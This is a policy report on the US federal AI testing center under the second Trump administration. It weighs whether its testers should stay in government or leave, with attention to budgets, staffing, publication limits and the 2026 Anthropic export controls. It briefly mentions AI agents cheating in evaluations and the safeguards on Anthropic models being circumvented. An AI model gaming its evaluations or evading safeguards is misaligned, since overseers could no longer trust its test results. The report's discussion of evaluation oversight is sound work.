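# Keeping Government AI Safety Expertise Alive Under a Hostile Administration

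## The federal AI testing center and what restoring its expertise would require

Several governments employ specialists who test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. In the United States, they work in a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The second Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls it CAISI for the whole period after June 2025.

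An official who does this work under an administration that does not share its original aims can stay or leave. Staying means continuing the testing as far as superiors allow and preserving the skills, security clearances and files until a friendlier government arrives. Leaving means building something similar in an AI company, an independent testing group, a think tank or a state government. People who agree about the dangers of AI disagree about which is better. Much of their disagreement is about factual questions, such as how fast skills and clearances decay, who takes the vacated post, and how long a government needs to rebuild a team. Here, the better choice is the one that lets a later government recover its expertise soonest.

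### What the institute was set up to do

Biden directed the Commerce Department to set up the institute, partly to carry out work that his executive order on AI had given the department. The United States announced it at the British government's AI Safety Summit in late 2023 (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*), and Britain created a counterpart at about the same time. The institute's job was to write guidelines for safe AI and to test new models. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. Paul Christiano took charge of testing. He had led a team at OpenAI that worked to make language models behave as intended, and had started the testing project that later became METR, an independent evaluation group. His assignment was to "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", meaning the most capable models of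 the day, with a focus on abilities that bear on national security (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

The institute could not order companies to hand anything over, so it depended on voluntary agreements. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with it on safety evaluations of their major models, and these agreements let government staff test a model before its public release. Google, Apple and Meta also signed up to help with guidelines and standards, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not, Meyer notes. The institute's lack of regulatory power probably made it easier for companies to agree, but it also left them free to stop cooperating.

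An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and the word covers several kinds of work. The simplest resembles an exam, with factual questions and known answers. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, pointed out in March 2025, in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, that evaluators were already turning to simulated tasks, in which the model has to operate a computer or write working software, because the interesting question had become what models can do and no longer what they know. There are also uplift evaluations, which compare what people achieve with an AI system's help and without it. The center asked for public comment on draft guidance for these on 24 November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

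Running such a test takes a lot of work, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Somebody has to build a test that resembles the real danger, which for chemical, biological or nuclear risks means working with agencies such as the Department of Energy. Testers then try many scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a long task, because a poor scaffold can make a dangerous model look harmless. After the run, the score means little until somebody experienced has read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it reached an answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty.

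### January to June 2025

On the first day of the new administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, sent a memo suggesting that agencies consider firing their probationary employees. These are newly hired civil servants, people who have moved between agencies and sometimes people newly promoted to management, and they are much easier to fire than other federal staff. Ball observed that virtually everyone at the institute was probationary because it was so new. Trump also rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not abolish the institute.

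The institute was also losing its leaders. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, and in early February Kelly announced that she was leaving too. She wrote that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. Days later, the American delegation went to an AI summit in Paris without the institute's staff.

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing. Axios described the institute as "gutted", and other commentators took a similar view. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) treated the loss of expertise as all but certain. Axios (2025) could not tell at the time whether the administration was targeting the institute for its subject or only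 dismissing whoever was easiest to fire.

The dismissals that followed were far smaller. On Monday 3 March NIST let go 73 probationary employees, of whom 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, and Axios (2025) reported that there were no technical staff among them. The other 31 came from the rest of an agency of roughly 3,400. None of the reports gives a figure for the institute itself, but it cannot have lost more than 31 people in that round, and the people who ran its tests appear to have kept their jobs. Ball, writing the same month, also treated the threat to the institute as past. Christiano was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. So accounts that say the administration fired the institute's staff wholesale in early 2025 are describing a plan that was not carried out. Nobody has published a count of resignations, though,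 and weeks of expecting to be fired may well have led some staff to leave.

Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that in March NIST also instructed scientists who partnered with the institute to remove references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". In early June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the center's new name. On 10 June, NIST's acting director told an advisory committee that the center would stay inside NIST and act as industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025). The center would continue testing and writing guidance. Its new duties included speaking for the United States against foreign regulation of American technology.

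Renaming the institute was not hostile in itself. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had said in February that he would reintroduce a bill to rename it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and he had earlier joined a Democrat in asking for more money for the institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had opposed the layoffs, welcomed the June announcement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

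### The administration's reasons, and how hostile it was

Lutnick argued that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer face such limits. The center would instead use the department's expertise to understand what AI systems can do and to find "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad" (quoted in CIO Dive). Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". Both statements reflect the view that falling behind China is the main danger to the country, that rules written for speculative harms slow American companies, and that the Biden administration had used the language of safety to push its social views onto the technology.

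Ball, who wanted to keep the institute and give it more money, thought the last complaint half right. In his view, the Biden-era idea of AI safety had grown to include algorithmic bias and misinformation as well as catastrophe, which had made the subject divisive. But the institute's staff mostly worried about catastrophe, and Ball knew of nothing they had published that pushed a progressive agenda. Frazier answered a different argument, that removing risk-averse staff would let AI advance faster, by saying that NIST carries out policies others have chosen and does not set the nation's AI priorities. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official under Biden, similarly told Axios that even an administration that wanted a new policy would do best to keep nonpartisan technical staff to carry it out. Lutnick had seemed to agree at his confirmation hearing, where he called NIST "an essential hub of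 knowledge" and promised a "light-touch" approach built on standards.

"Hostile" is therefore a matter of degree. An administration may dislike the vocabulary of AI safety, the aim of restraining companies, the publication of findings that embarrass it, or government testing of models altogether. The Trump administration made its dislike of the first two plain in 2025. Evidence of the third came in June 2026, when it stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Most of the evidence suggests that it does not object to testing itself. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center a long list of tasks. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reports that the center was looking for more AI experts in March 2026, and a NIST news list shows that it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April. Officials whose superiors object only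 to the word "safety" can go on testing under another word, but they have much less reason to stay if their superiors suppress the results.

### The center's mandate, money and staff

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current duties. The center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign systems, including for backdoors (hidden means of access left by a developer), and works on evaluation methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Most of this would have been familiar to the institute's staff in 2024, but the center pays more attention to foreign rivals and is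 now charged with resisting shared international rules instead of helping to build them. It has had no permanent director since July 2026, when NIST's head, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

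Published figures for the center's budget range from $10 million to about $15 million a year, depending on whether they include an award from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government. Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal year 2026, out of $55 million for AI research at NIST and $1.85 billion for the whole agency, according to a letter from House members (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The fund had awarded the institute another $10 million in July 2024 (General Services Administration, 2024). IFP spreads that award over fiscal years 2025 and 2026 and adds half of it to the appropriation, for a total of roughly $15 million. The Associated Press gives only the $10 million figure (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

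IFP and Transformer call the fund's money a loan, but Representative Haley Stevens told FedScoop that it was a one-time grant. On IFP's schedule, the money ran out when the fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, so $10 million is the better guide to what the center can count on until Congress agrees on a larger amount. The choice of budget figure also explains why the Associated Press reports that Britain's institute spends eight times as much as the American one, while Transformer reports almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

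A reasonable guess is that the center has a few dozen staff, but a firm headcount is harder to find. Transformer reports that Britain's institute has more than three times as many. IFP estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people and $15 million for about 43, leaving nothing for computing.

### Six parts of the capacity to test

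A later government that wanted this capacity back would need skilled people, tacit knowledge, security clearances, access agreements with companies, test suites and records, and a legal mandate. Some of these last longer than others.

Skilled people are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than the government does. IFP bases its estimates on a federal salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary scale in Washington in 2025, and thinks senior researchers would need more. A later government can try to rehire people who left, but tacit knowledge, the skill people have but cannot fully write down, is harder to recover. Examples include sensing that a score is too low to believe and spotting where in a long transcript a model began to cheat. New staff learn this mainly by working next to someone who has it. The knowledge therefore belongs to a team as much as to its members, and a team that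 breaks up may lose it even if every member keeps working in the field.

A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information, and it can be used only in a job that requires one. The center's mandate is to run unclassified evaluations, so staff without clearances can do much of its work, but not all of it. IFP argues that the center needs classified material from the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to judge how models are used abroad and what new risks are emerging.

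Access agreements stay with the institution when an official resigns, although a company may sign a similar one with the official's next employer. Because the agreements are voluntary, a new administration also cannot assume that it will inherit working ones.

People disagree about how long test suites last. IFP expects that a suite could run for many years before it needed major updates. About a year earlier, Ball reported a common complaint in the field that the best models beat new tests so quickly that evaluation is in crisis. If the complaint is right, tests archived in 2026 will be of little direct use in 2029. The records around them should stay useful longer, since they show which setups failed, what a company disclosed and why the testers distrusted a result. Such records are a large part of an organization's institutional memory, along with its contacts, routines and what its staff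 remember of past decisions.

The legal mandate is the weakest of the six. Congress has funded the center without writing its duties into law. Biden directed its creation, Lutnick changed its purpose through an announcement, and the AI Action Plan tells agencies what they "should" do, which IFP points out is not binding. A hostile secretary could close the center with little trouble. A friendly one could rewrite its mandate in a day, so the mandate may be both the quickest of the six to restore and the easiest to lose again.

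### Who can stay

How much choice government staff have about staying depends on their terms of employment. Agencies hire career civil servants on merit and expect them to serve presidents of either party. These employees gain real protection against dismissal after probation, which typically lasts a year. Most of the staff who joined the institute in 2024 and stayed would have finished probation during 2025, while anyone hired through the March 2026 recruiting call is probably still on it. The administration chooses political appointees itself, and they normally leave when it does, whether or not they want to stay.

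Others are on loan. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, state or nonprofit can temporarily lend an employee to a federal agency (an IPA assignment), and agencies can also lend staff to each other. IFP lists both as stopgaps for the center. The political scientist Rob Reich, an early senior adviser, came on public service leave from Stanford University. People with a post to return to give up little by leaving, and leaving at the end of a term does not signal protest. The choice between staying and leaving is hard mainly for career officials, who could remain until 2029 and would give up a protected position if they left.

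### What would count as restoration

Restoration means the government can again test advanced AI systems, and act on the results, after a change of administration. Measuring it requires two dates. The earlier is the date of the first competent evaluation, in which government staff test a current frontier model for a serious danger, with a setup strong enough for a low score to be evidence of low risk, and deliver the result to officials who can use it. The last condition is needed because the government can run tests without using the results. In 2026 the center apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the administration forced the model offline, and Transformer found that the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

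The later date is when the center reaches full capacity. By then it can do the same for every important new model, American or foreign, across cyber, biological and chemical risks, using classified information where needed, and can replace its tests as models become too capable for them. IFP estimates that everything now on the center's list would cost $84 million a year, more than five times the center's funding in fiscal year 2026. By that standard, the United States has never had full capacity under either president, and a later government would be building much of it for the first time.

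The two dates could be years apart. A dozen experienced testers with working company agreements might produce a sound evaluation soon after a new president took office, while full capacity would have to wait for appropriations, hiring and clearances. An official's choice can also help with only one of the dates. Someone who stays and keeps a single test running brings the first date forward, while someone who leaves and trains twenty evaluators at a nonprofit may do more for the second, if some of them are willing to work for the government.

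The next president takes office on 20 January 2029. By then, an official who left when Kelly did, in February 2025, will have been out of government for almost four years, and one who resigns in December 2026 will have been out for a little over two. The wait will be longer if the next president shares the present administration's outlook.

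## The case for staying in government

In the first weeks of the second Trump administration, the commentator Matthew Yglesias urged federal officials not to resign. He wrote in his newsletter, Slow Boring, that Trump wanted to replace the whole civil service but could not, so the plan depended on people quitting. Officials who stayed would force Trump to fire them and to face the legal and political consequences.

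Yglesias contrasted one official who resigned with two who stayed until they were forced out. Christopher Wray, the FBI director, resigned before Trump could dismiss him, so Trump did not have to invent a reason. Rohit Chopra, who ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stayed until Trump fired him. Phyllis Fong, the Agriculture Department's inspector general, went back to work after a dismissal that Yglesias considered illegal, and complied when security staff walked her out. Yglesias thought that firing someone for doing their job makes news in a way that a quiet resignation does not.

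Yglesias also warned about reassignment. In January 2025 the Justice Department reassigned at least 15 experienced career staff, mostly to immigration-related work, and Corey Amundson, the senior career official for public corruption cases, resigned rather than move. Yglesias thought this served Trump well because it took experienced people off sensitive work and gave those who could earn more elsewhere a reason to leave. Liberals who disliked the new assignments would also be tempted to praise the people who refused them. He preferred to praise those who accepted, partly because the government would need their expertise again. Trump "won't be president forever", he wrote, and some future misfortune might even change Trump's mind. Like the Justice Department's lawyers, AI testers can earn far more outside government.

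The advice came with conditions. Officials should carry out lawful orders, even foolish ones, without sabotaging them. They should refuse unlawful orders, ask for doubtful instructions in writing and keep a record of abuses. These conditions matter especially for a testing unit, because nobody can use a test result they suspect the tester slanted, and that suspicion could easily outlast the administration.

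Most of the speakers at a webinar of the American Constitution Society, a liberal lawyers' group, also favored staying (The Washington Times, 2024). Jennifer Nou, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked civil servants to document the evidence on the issues they handled, but did not want this to be read as support for "resistance". Persuasion's *Don’t Quit, You Wavering Bureaucrat* made the case for staying to senior staff who had expected to retire from their agencies. Alison Green, a workplace adviser, gave a more practical reason on KNPR (2025): workers who are fired or laid off can claim unemployment benefits.

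### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People in a declining organization can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes them put off leaving and gives voice time to work. Easy exit tends to weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained most effectively, are often the first to leave. But the possibility of exit also strengthens voice, since managers can ignore a critic who will never leave.

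Threatening to resign works only on managers who want to keep their staff. In February 2025, when NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of people, the administration would have welcomed a tester's resignation. By May 2026 it had begun to rely on its testers, and the same threat would have been more effective. So an official may have gained influence simply by staying through the first year.

In Hirschman's terms, Yglesias objected to exit without voice. Joe Spielberger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said at the 2024 webinar that mass resignations had been effective against Trump in his first term. Mass resignation uses exit as a form of voice, and it depends on numbers and publicity. The resignations of a few dozen technical staff unknown to the public would probably get one day's coverage.

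Hirschman also saw a danger in staying. Some officials in the Johnson administration doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign, and he described how a government can weaken such people's opposition by giving them the role of official dissenter. Their colleagues come to expect the objection, listen politely and carry on with the policy. But he also pointed out that nobody can fully exit from a public policy. An AI tester who resigns will still live with the consequences of whatever the government fails to test.

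### Advice to people working on AI policy

In February 2025 a federal employee who had worked on AI governance for almost four years asked a careers adviser whether to stay. The employee was not in a leadership position, had doubted the job's effectiveness even before the upheaval, and was considering moving to the Agriculture Department or leaving government for at least four years. The adviser answered in *Ask a career advisor*, from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want their careers to do good. She said staying "could be worth it", mainly because American AI policy might be the most important way to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in the near future. Few people in government understood the subject well, she said, and the shortage might get worse, which would make each person who remained matter more.

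She qualified her advice to stay by warning about burnout and telling the employee not to be miserable in an unsustainable job. She named the RAND Corporation, the Brookings Institution and the Secure AI Project as organizations with suitable openings, though other departing federal staff might be competing for them. She also expected the government to gradually become more stable. This proved partly right for AI testing. The mass dismissals at NIST did not happen, but the center has had three directors or acting directors since April 2026, one of whom lasted four days.

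Some evidence supports the warning about morale. In *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce*, Fenizia and Makridis (2026) compared changes among federal employees after the 2025 personnel reforms with the trend in a comparison group, and found a lasting fall in engagement and job satisfaction and a temporary rise in burnout. Their figures cover the federal workforce, not AI testers in particular, but they make it harder to assume that people who stay will work as well as before.

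Samuel (2025), in *I'm doing good work in my government job. Should I quit anyway?*, answered a federal policy employee who valued the work but feared complicity. She suggested that someone might do more good by staying if their job was somewhat removed from the administration's most controversial actions, or if they could argue for better policies at critical moments when a replacement would not. She added that in a democracy, government employees are supposed to follow an elected president's decisions, even ones they dislike. This reason applies even if staying achieves little, and it rules out staying to obstruct.

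In early 2025, AI testing was a fairly quiet part of the government, so Samuel's point about distance from controversy applied well to it. A year later, the president's closest advisers were fighting over AI testing. Testers no longer had much distance from controversy, but they were far more likely to be present at a critical moment.

### The administration turns to testing

Senior officials mostly treated worries about AI as exaggerated before Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser at the time, had complained of a "doomer industrial complex". By early May 2026, Anthropic had made a preview of Mythos available to about 50 companies, and the White House opposed its plan to extend access to 120. Officials were now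 discussing a formal government review of new models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might be released only after they had "been proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

On 5 May the center announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which had stayed out of the Biden-era arrangements. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before their public release, assess them again afterwards and do other research. The center also said it had already completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased.

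That is the best evidence for staying. The number is the agency's own and does not show how thorough the tests were, but no team could have started from nothing and done this in the few weeks since Mythos appeared. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), observers had expected the center to give up safety work and promote faster AI development. The center kept testing, and when the administration changed its mind, it had people to call on. Yglesias had suggested that a misfortune might make Trump reconsider, though he was thinking of organized crime and terrorism. Those who stayed had expected to wait for a new president, but the Trump administration wanted their help after about fifteen months.

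They cannot take all the credit, since the unit survived partly because the administration dropped its plan for large layoffs. Being useful also had drawbacks. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that around the time Mythos appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In April the White House also removed Collin Burns, the center's new head. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the new testing agreements and gave no explanation.

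Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman she worried that evaluation would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". Critics quoted by Platformer feared that officials would hold back models they considered "woke", or use approval to extract favors from companies. If that happened, testers who had stayed to protect the public would be helping to justify political decisions on technical grounds. The published record of 2026 contains no case of the center's staff doing this, but their results also became harder for outsiders to check.

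### The June decision on Anthropic's models

According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, warned the administration in June that people could get around the safeguards on Mythos and another new Anthropic model, Fable. The warning went first to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 12 June Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the government was placing sweeping export controls on both models. Amodei called back that night, having realized that Anthropic would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick told him that was the goal.

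Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem. A US official told Axios that the center and the National Security Agency (NSA) decided the company's changes were not good enough, and that Anthropic then made further changes. The heads of several agencies gradually gave their approval, and the models returned on 1 July.

This can be read as a sign that the center's expertise survived and the government needed it. Without testers, the department would have had to take Anthropic's word that its repairs worked or leave that decision entirely to the NSA. Transformer, however, judges that the center "has been sidelined". The center's head at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and later joined technical meetings with the company, but the decision to impose controls came out of a struggle among presidential advisers,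 cabinet members and business leaders.

These accounts are compatible because they mostly concern different weeks. The center seems to have had little say in whether the models went offline but a real say in when they came back. The evidence for its role in their return is weaker, because it comes from one unnamed official who had an interest in making the government's review look rigorous and who gave the NSA equal credit.

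Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. Comparing models is the center's ordinary work, but neither Axios nor Transformer reports that such a comparison played any part in the order of 12 June. Technical staff who stay in government can be competent and still have little influence if their superiors decide the main question without them.

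A comparison with Britain supports this. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by the American center. A company might leave out a finding a government wanted to keep private, so this is weak evidence about the American testers' skill, but it does suggest that outsiders can see much less of what they contribute than of what the British institute does.

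### What the center may still publish

On 9 June, three days before the export controls, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, this was a pause while the administration carried out Trump's new executive order on AI, which assigned other agencies to build a classified testing process.

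The halt was narrower than most descriptions of it. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research", but the center had published two assessments of Chinese models in July. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, the center judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, roughly equal in overall ability to an OpenAI model released about six months earlier. Six days later, the center and its British counterpart published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's list of the center's updates also includes a later item on GLM-5.3 and guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing.

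American models are one of two missing subjects. They appear in the Kimi K3 assessment, but only as a comparison group. The last report on NIST's list that is plainly about a single American model is a joint test with the British institute, from when the center still had its original name. The June order may therefore have closed off mainly reports that the public was hoping for, rather than reports it was used to getting.

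The other is Chinese propaganda and censorship. In its own AI Action Plan, the administration had told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions and to publish results where appropriate. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August that the center had reportedly dropped these tests from its latest evaluations. He asked why, and whether they would continue.

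Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, had already objected in June, asking Kratsios and Cairncross to let the center publish "to the extent possible" and arguing that its findings help American researchers and companies and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. So the center kept allies in both parties while it was losing its ability to publish, and they gave the staff who stayed some outside support. By November, however, the administration had still not lifted the restriction.

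### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration planned to move the three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

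Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Its defenders think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. The center's problem in June was that the people making the decision barely used it, and more direct access to them might fix this. But that access would also let those officials pressure the testers, and outsiders could not tell if this happened as long as the center cannot publish its assessments of American models.

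The move could also affect how much expertise a later president inherits. White House staff usually leave when the president does. If the three officials keep their posts at Commerce, they can return to them in January 2029 or sooner. Otherwise, the center may lose three of its most experienced people because they stayed in government and did well.

### Whether a team that cannot publish keeps its skills

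Testers learn mainly by running tests and reading the results with colleagues, and they can do both without publishing anything. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that the center's staff were still in practice in the summer of 2026. They and the British team released it seven days after the model came out. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the most capable American models completed 28.5. The testers ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, so the companies were presumably still giving special access to at least one of the two governments.

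The NSA is another reason to doubt that secrecy alone ruins a technical team. It keeps most of its work secret, yet Budd, even while arguing for publication, called its cybersecurity expertise "world-class". But the NSA is large enough for its specialists to check one another. A center with a few dozen staff has few people who can catch a colleague's mistake, so it relies more on outside researchers, who can only criticize work they can read.

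Publishing also makes a team write down what it knows. According to NIST, the center's research blog has a post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, and a new employee can learn from it even if everyone who wrote it has left. Good researchers also like to publish, so a unit that forbids it will probably find hiring harder. The likely damage is gradual, with fewer good applicants, more undetected errors and a thinner written record. The center still publishes its methods, which should slow the damage.

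Those who favor staying reply that a sidelined team can be restored faster than a new one can be built. A new president could lift the publication order and change the reporting line in the first week, and the testers would already know the current models, their contacts at the companies and the weak points of their own tests. An administration that inherited an empty office would have to recruit people first. The center's experience in 2026 supports this argument, since it went from being neglected to judging Anthropic's repairs in about two months.

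This reply depends on the team still practicing on the most capable models and keeping enough of its experienced members. Both were true in July 2026, when Transformer's sources said frontier testing was continuing and Paul Christiano was still in charge of AI safety. By November the Associated Press was reporting departures, without saying how many. If the center loses access to American models, or its senior testers leave one by one, the people who stay will be preserving only the center's name and some files, and inheriting it would save a later government much less time.

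## The case for leaving for AI companies, independent testers and foreign institutes

In November 2026 federal testers still could not publish their assessments of American models, but METR, the independent evaluation group, could publish its own. On 20 November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* presented METR's tests of how much publicly available models might speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these abilities were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure, and they described their methods and robustness checks so that others could criticize them.

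The first reason to leave is that an official who can no longer work on the newest models in government, or let outsiders check the results, may be able to do both elsewhere.

Outside employers can also hire faster and pay more. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* calls federal hiring slow and opaque, and warns applicants that they may wait months for a reply. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Outside employers are also harder to shut down. A commerce secretary could close the federal center, but neither the secretary nor the president can abolish an AI company, a nonprofit in California or an agency in London. A president can still harm them. In June, export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline for almost three weeks, though the company kept its staff and its tests.

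People who leave can also say more. Two former officials told the Associated Press about the center's informal reporting to the White House, which serving staff could hardly have discussed. Even they asked for anonymity to protect former colleagues from repercussions, ABC News reports.

Leaving doesn't have to be permanent. 80,000 Hours notes that former White House staff often return to government later in more senior political roles. If the same is true of AI testers, someone who resigned in 2025 might come back in 2029 as the center's director, with the authority to rebuild it, while a colleague who stayed might still be several grades lower.

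### Where the institute's first leaders went

In 2024 the Department of Commerce announced five people who would help Elizabeth Kelly run the AI Safety Institute. Besides Paul Christiano and Rob Reich, they were Adam Russell, the chief vision officer; Mara Campbell, the acting chief operating officer and chief of staff; and Mark Latonero, who handled international engagement.

Kelly, who had overseen the institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Insurance Journal, 2025), is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Reich, who had been on leave from Stanford, soon spoke publicly about the purpose of such institutes in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. Christiano was still in his post in July 2026. That month Chris Fall, a later head of the center, resigned after three months, and *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*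 (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. The later careers of Russell, Campbell, Latonero and the engineers who ran the tests are less well documented.

This very small sample gives little support to the case for leaving. Judging by her title, Kelly works on spreading the benefits of AI, which would not keep a testing team's skills current. She knows how a government negotiates access to unreleased models, though, and a later administration could ask for her advice. Reich could return on another loan. But neither is known to have built the kind of replacement capacity that advocates of leaving have in mind. If any former staff have, they are probably among the less prominent engineers.

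### AI companies

A company's own testers see its models first, often while the developers can still change them, and can examine them more closely than any outsider can. There will soon be more of these jobs. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have told the White House that each will have an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary. The companies also aim to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance by the end of January.

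Companies are best at keeping two of the six parts of the government's capacity, skilled people and tacit knowledge, and do much less for the other four. An OpenAI employee has excellent access to OpenAI's models but no special access to Anthropic's, and so cannot do the comparative work that the center routinely does. When cybersecurity experts said in June that other leading models shared the weakness in Anthropic's, no company's testers could have settled the question in a way its competitors would accept. The employer also owns the tests and records and decides what to publish, so an official who resigned because the government was suppressing findings might face the same problem at a company.

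Geoffrey Irving thinks habit and groupthink keep company safety teams to a fairly narrow set of strategies, which is a further reason for caution. He led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining Britain's AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the technical safety work he cared about was best done inside a company, because companies have the scale and the deepest access. He calls this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave the institute. Some research, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the most capable models, does go most smoothly inside a company, but he thinks people there come to see that research as the important part. He was writing about safety research in general, though testers who work on only one company's models could easily develop similar blind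 spots.

The government would find it hard to rehire people from AI companies, mainly because senior researchers there can earn well over twice the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. A later administration might also distrust people from a particular company, as this one has distrusted people from Anthropic.

### Independent testers

METR is the clearest example of outside capacity that a later government could draw on. Business Insider visited its Berkeley office in July 2026, and 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the resulting article, puts its staff at 35. That is about as many as the federal center can afford. METR was offering up to $503,000 a year and still could not fill its posts. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but there were too few qualified people.

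An experienced federal tester could easily find useful work at METR. But because testers are scarce, METR, the companies and the government are competing for the same few people. Someone who moves from the center to METR does not add to the total number of testers, at least until they have trained others. A president who wanted to rebuild the center in 2029 would be recruiting from METR when it could not spare anyone, and would be offering its best-paid staff a pay cut of about 60 percent.

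METR keeps more of the six parts than a company does. Its staff stay in practice, it has its own test suites and working relationships with several developers, and it can publish. It has also contributed to standards for evaluators and helped propose frontier safety policies, which are written commitments by companies to take precautions as their models become more capable. By METR's account, most major developers have adopted such policies. A new government could use this published work on its first day, even if no one from METR joined. But METR has no legal mandate, and a resigning official's security clearance does not automatically transfer there.

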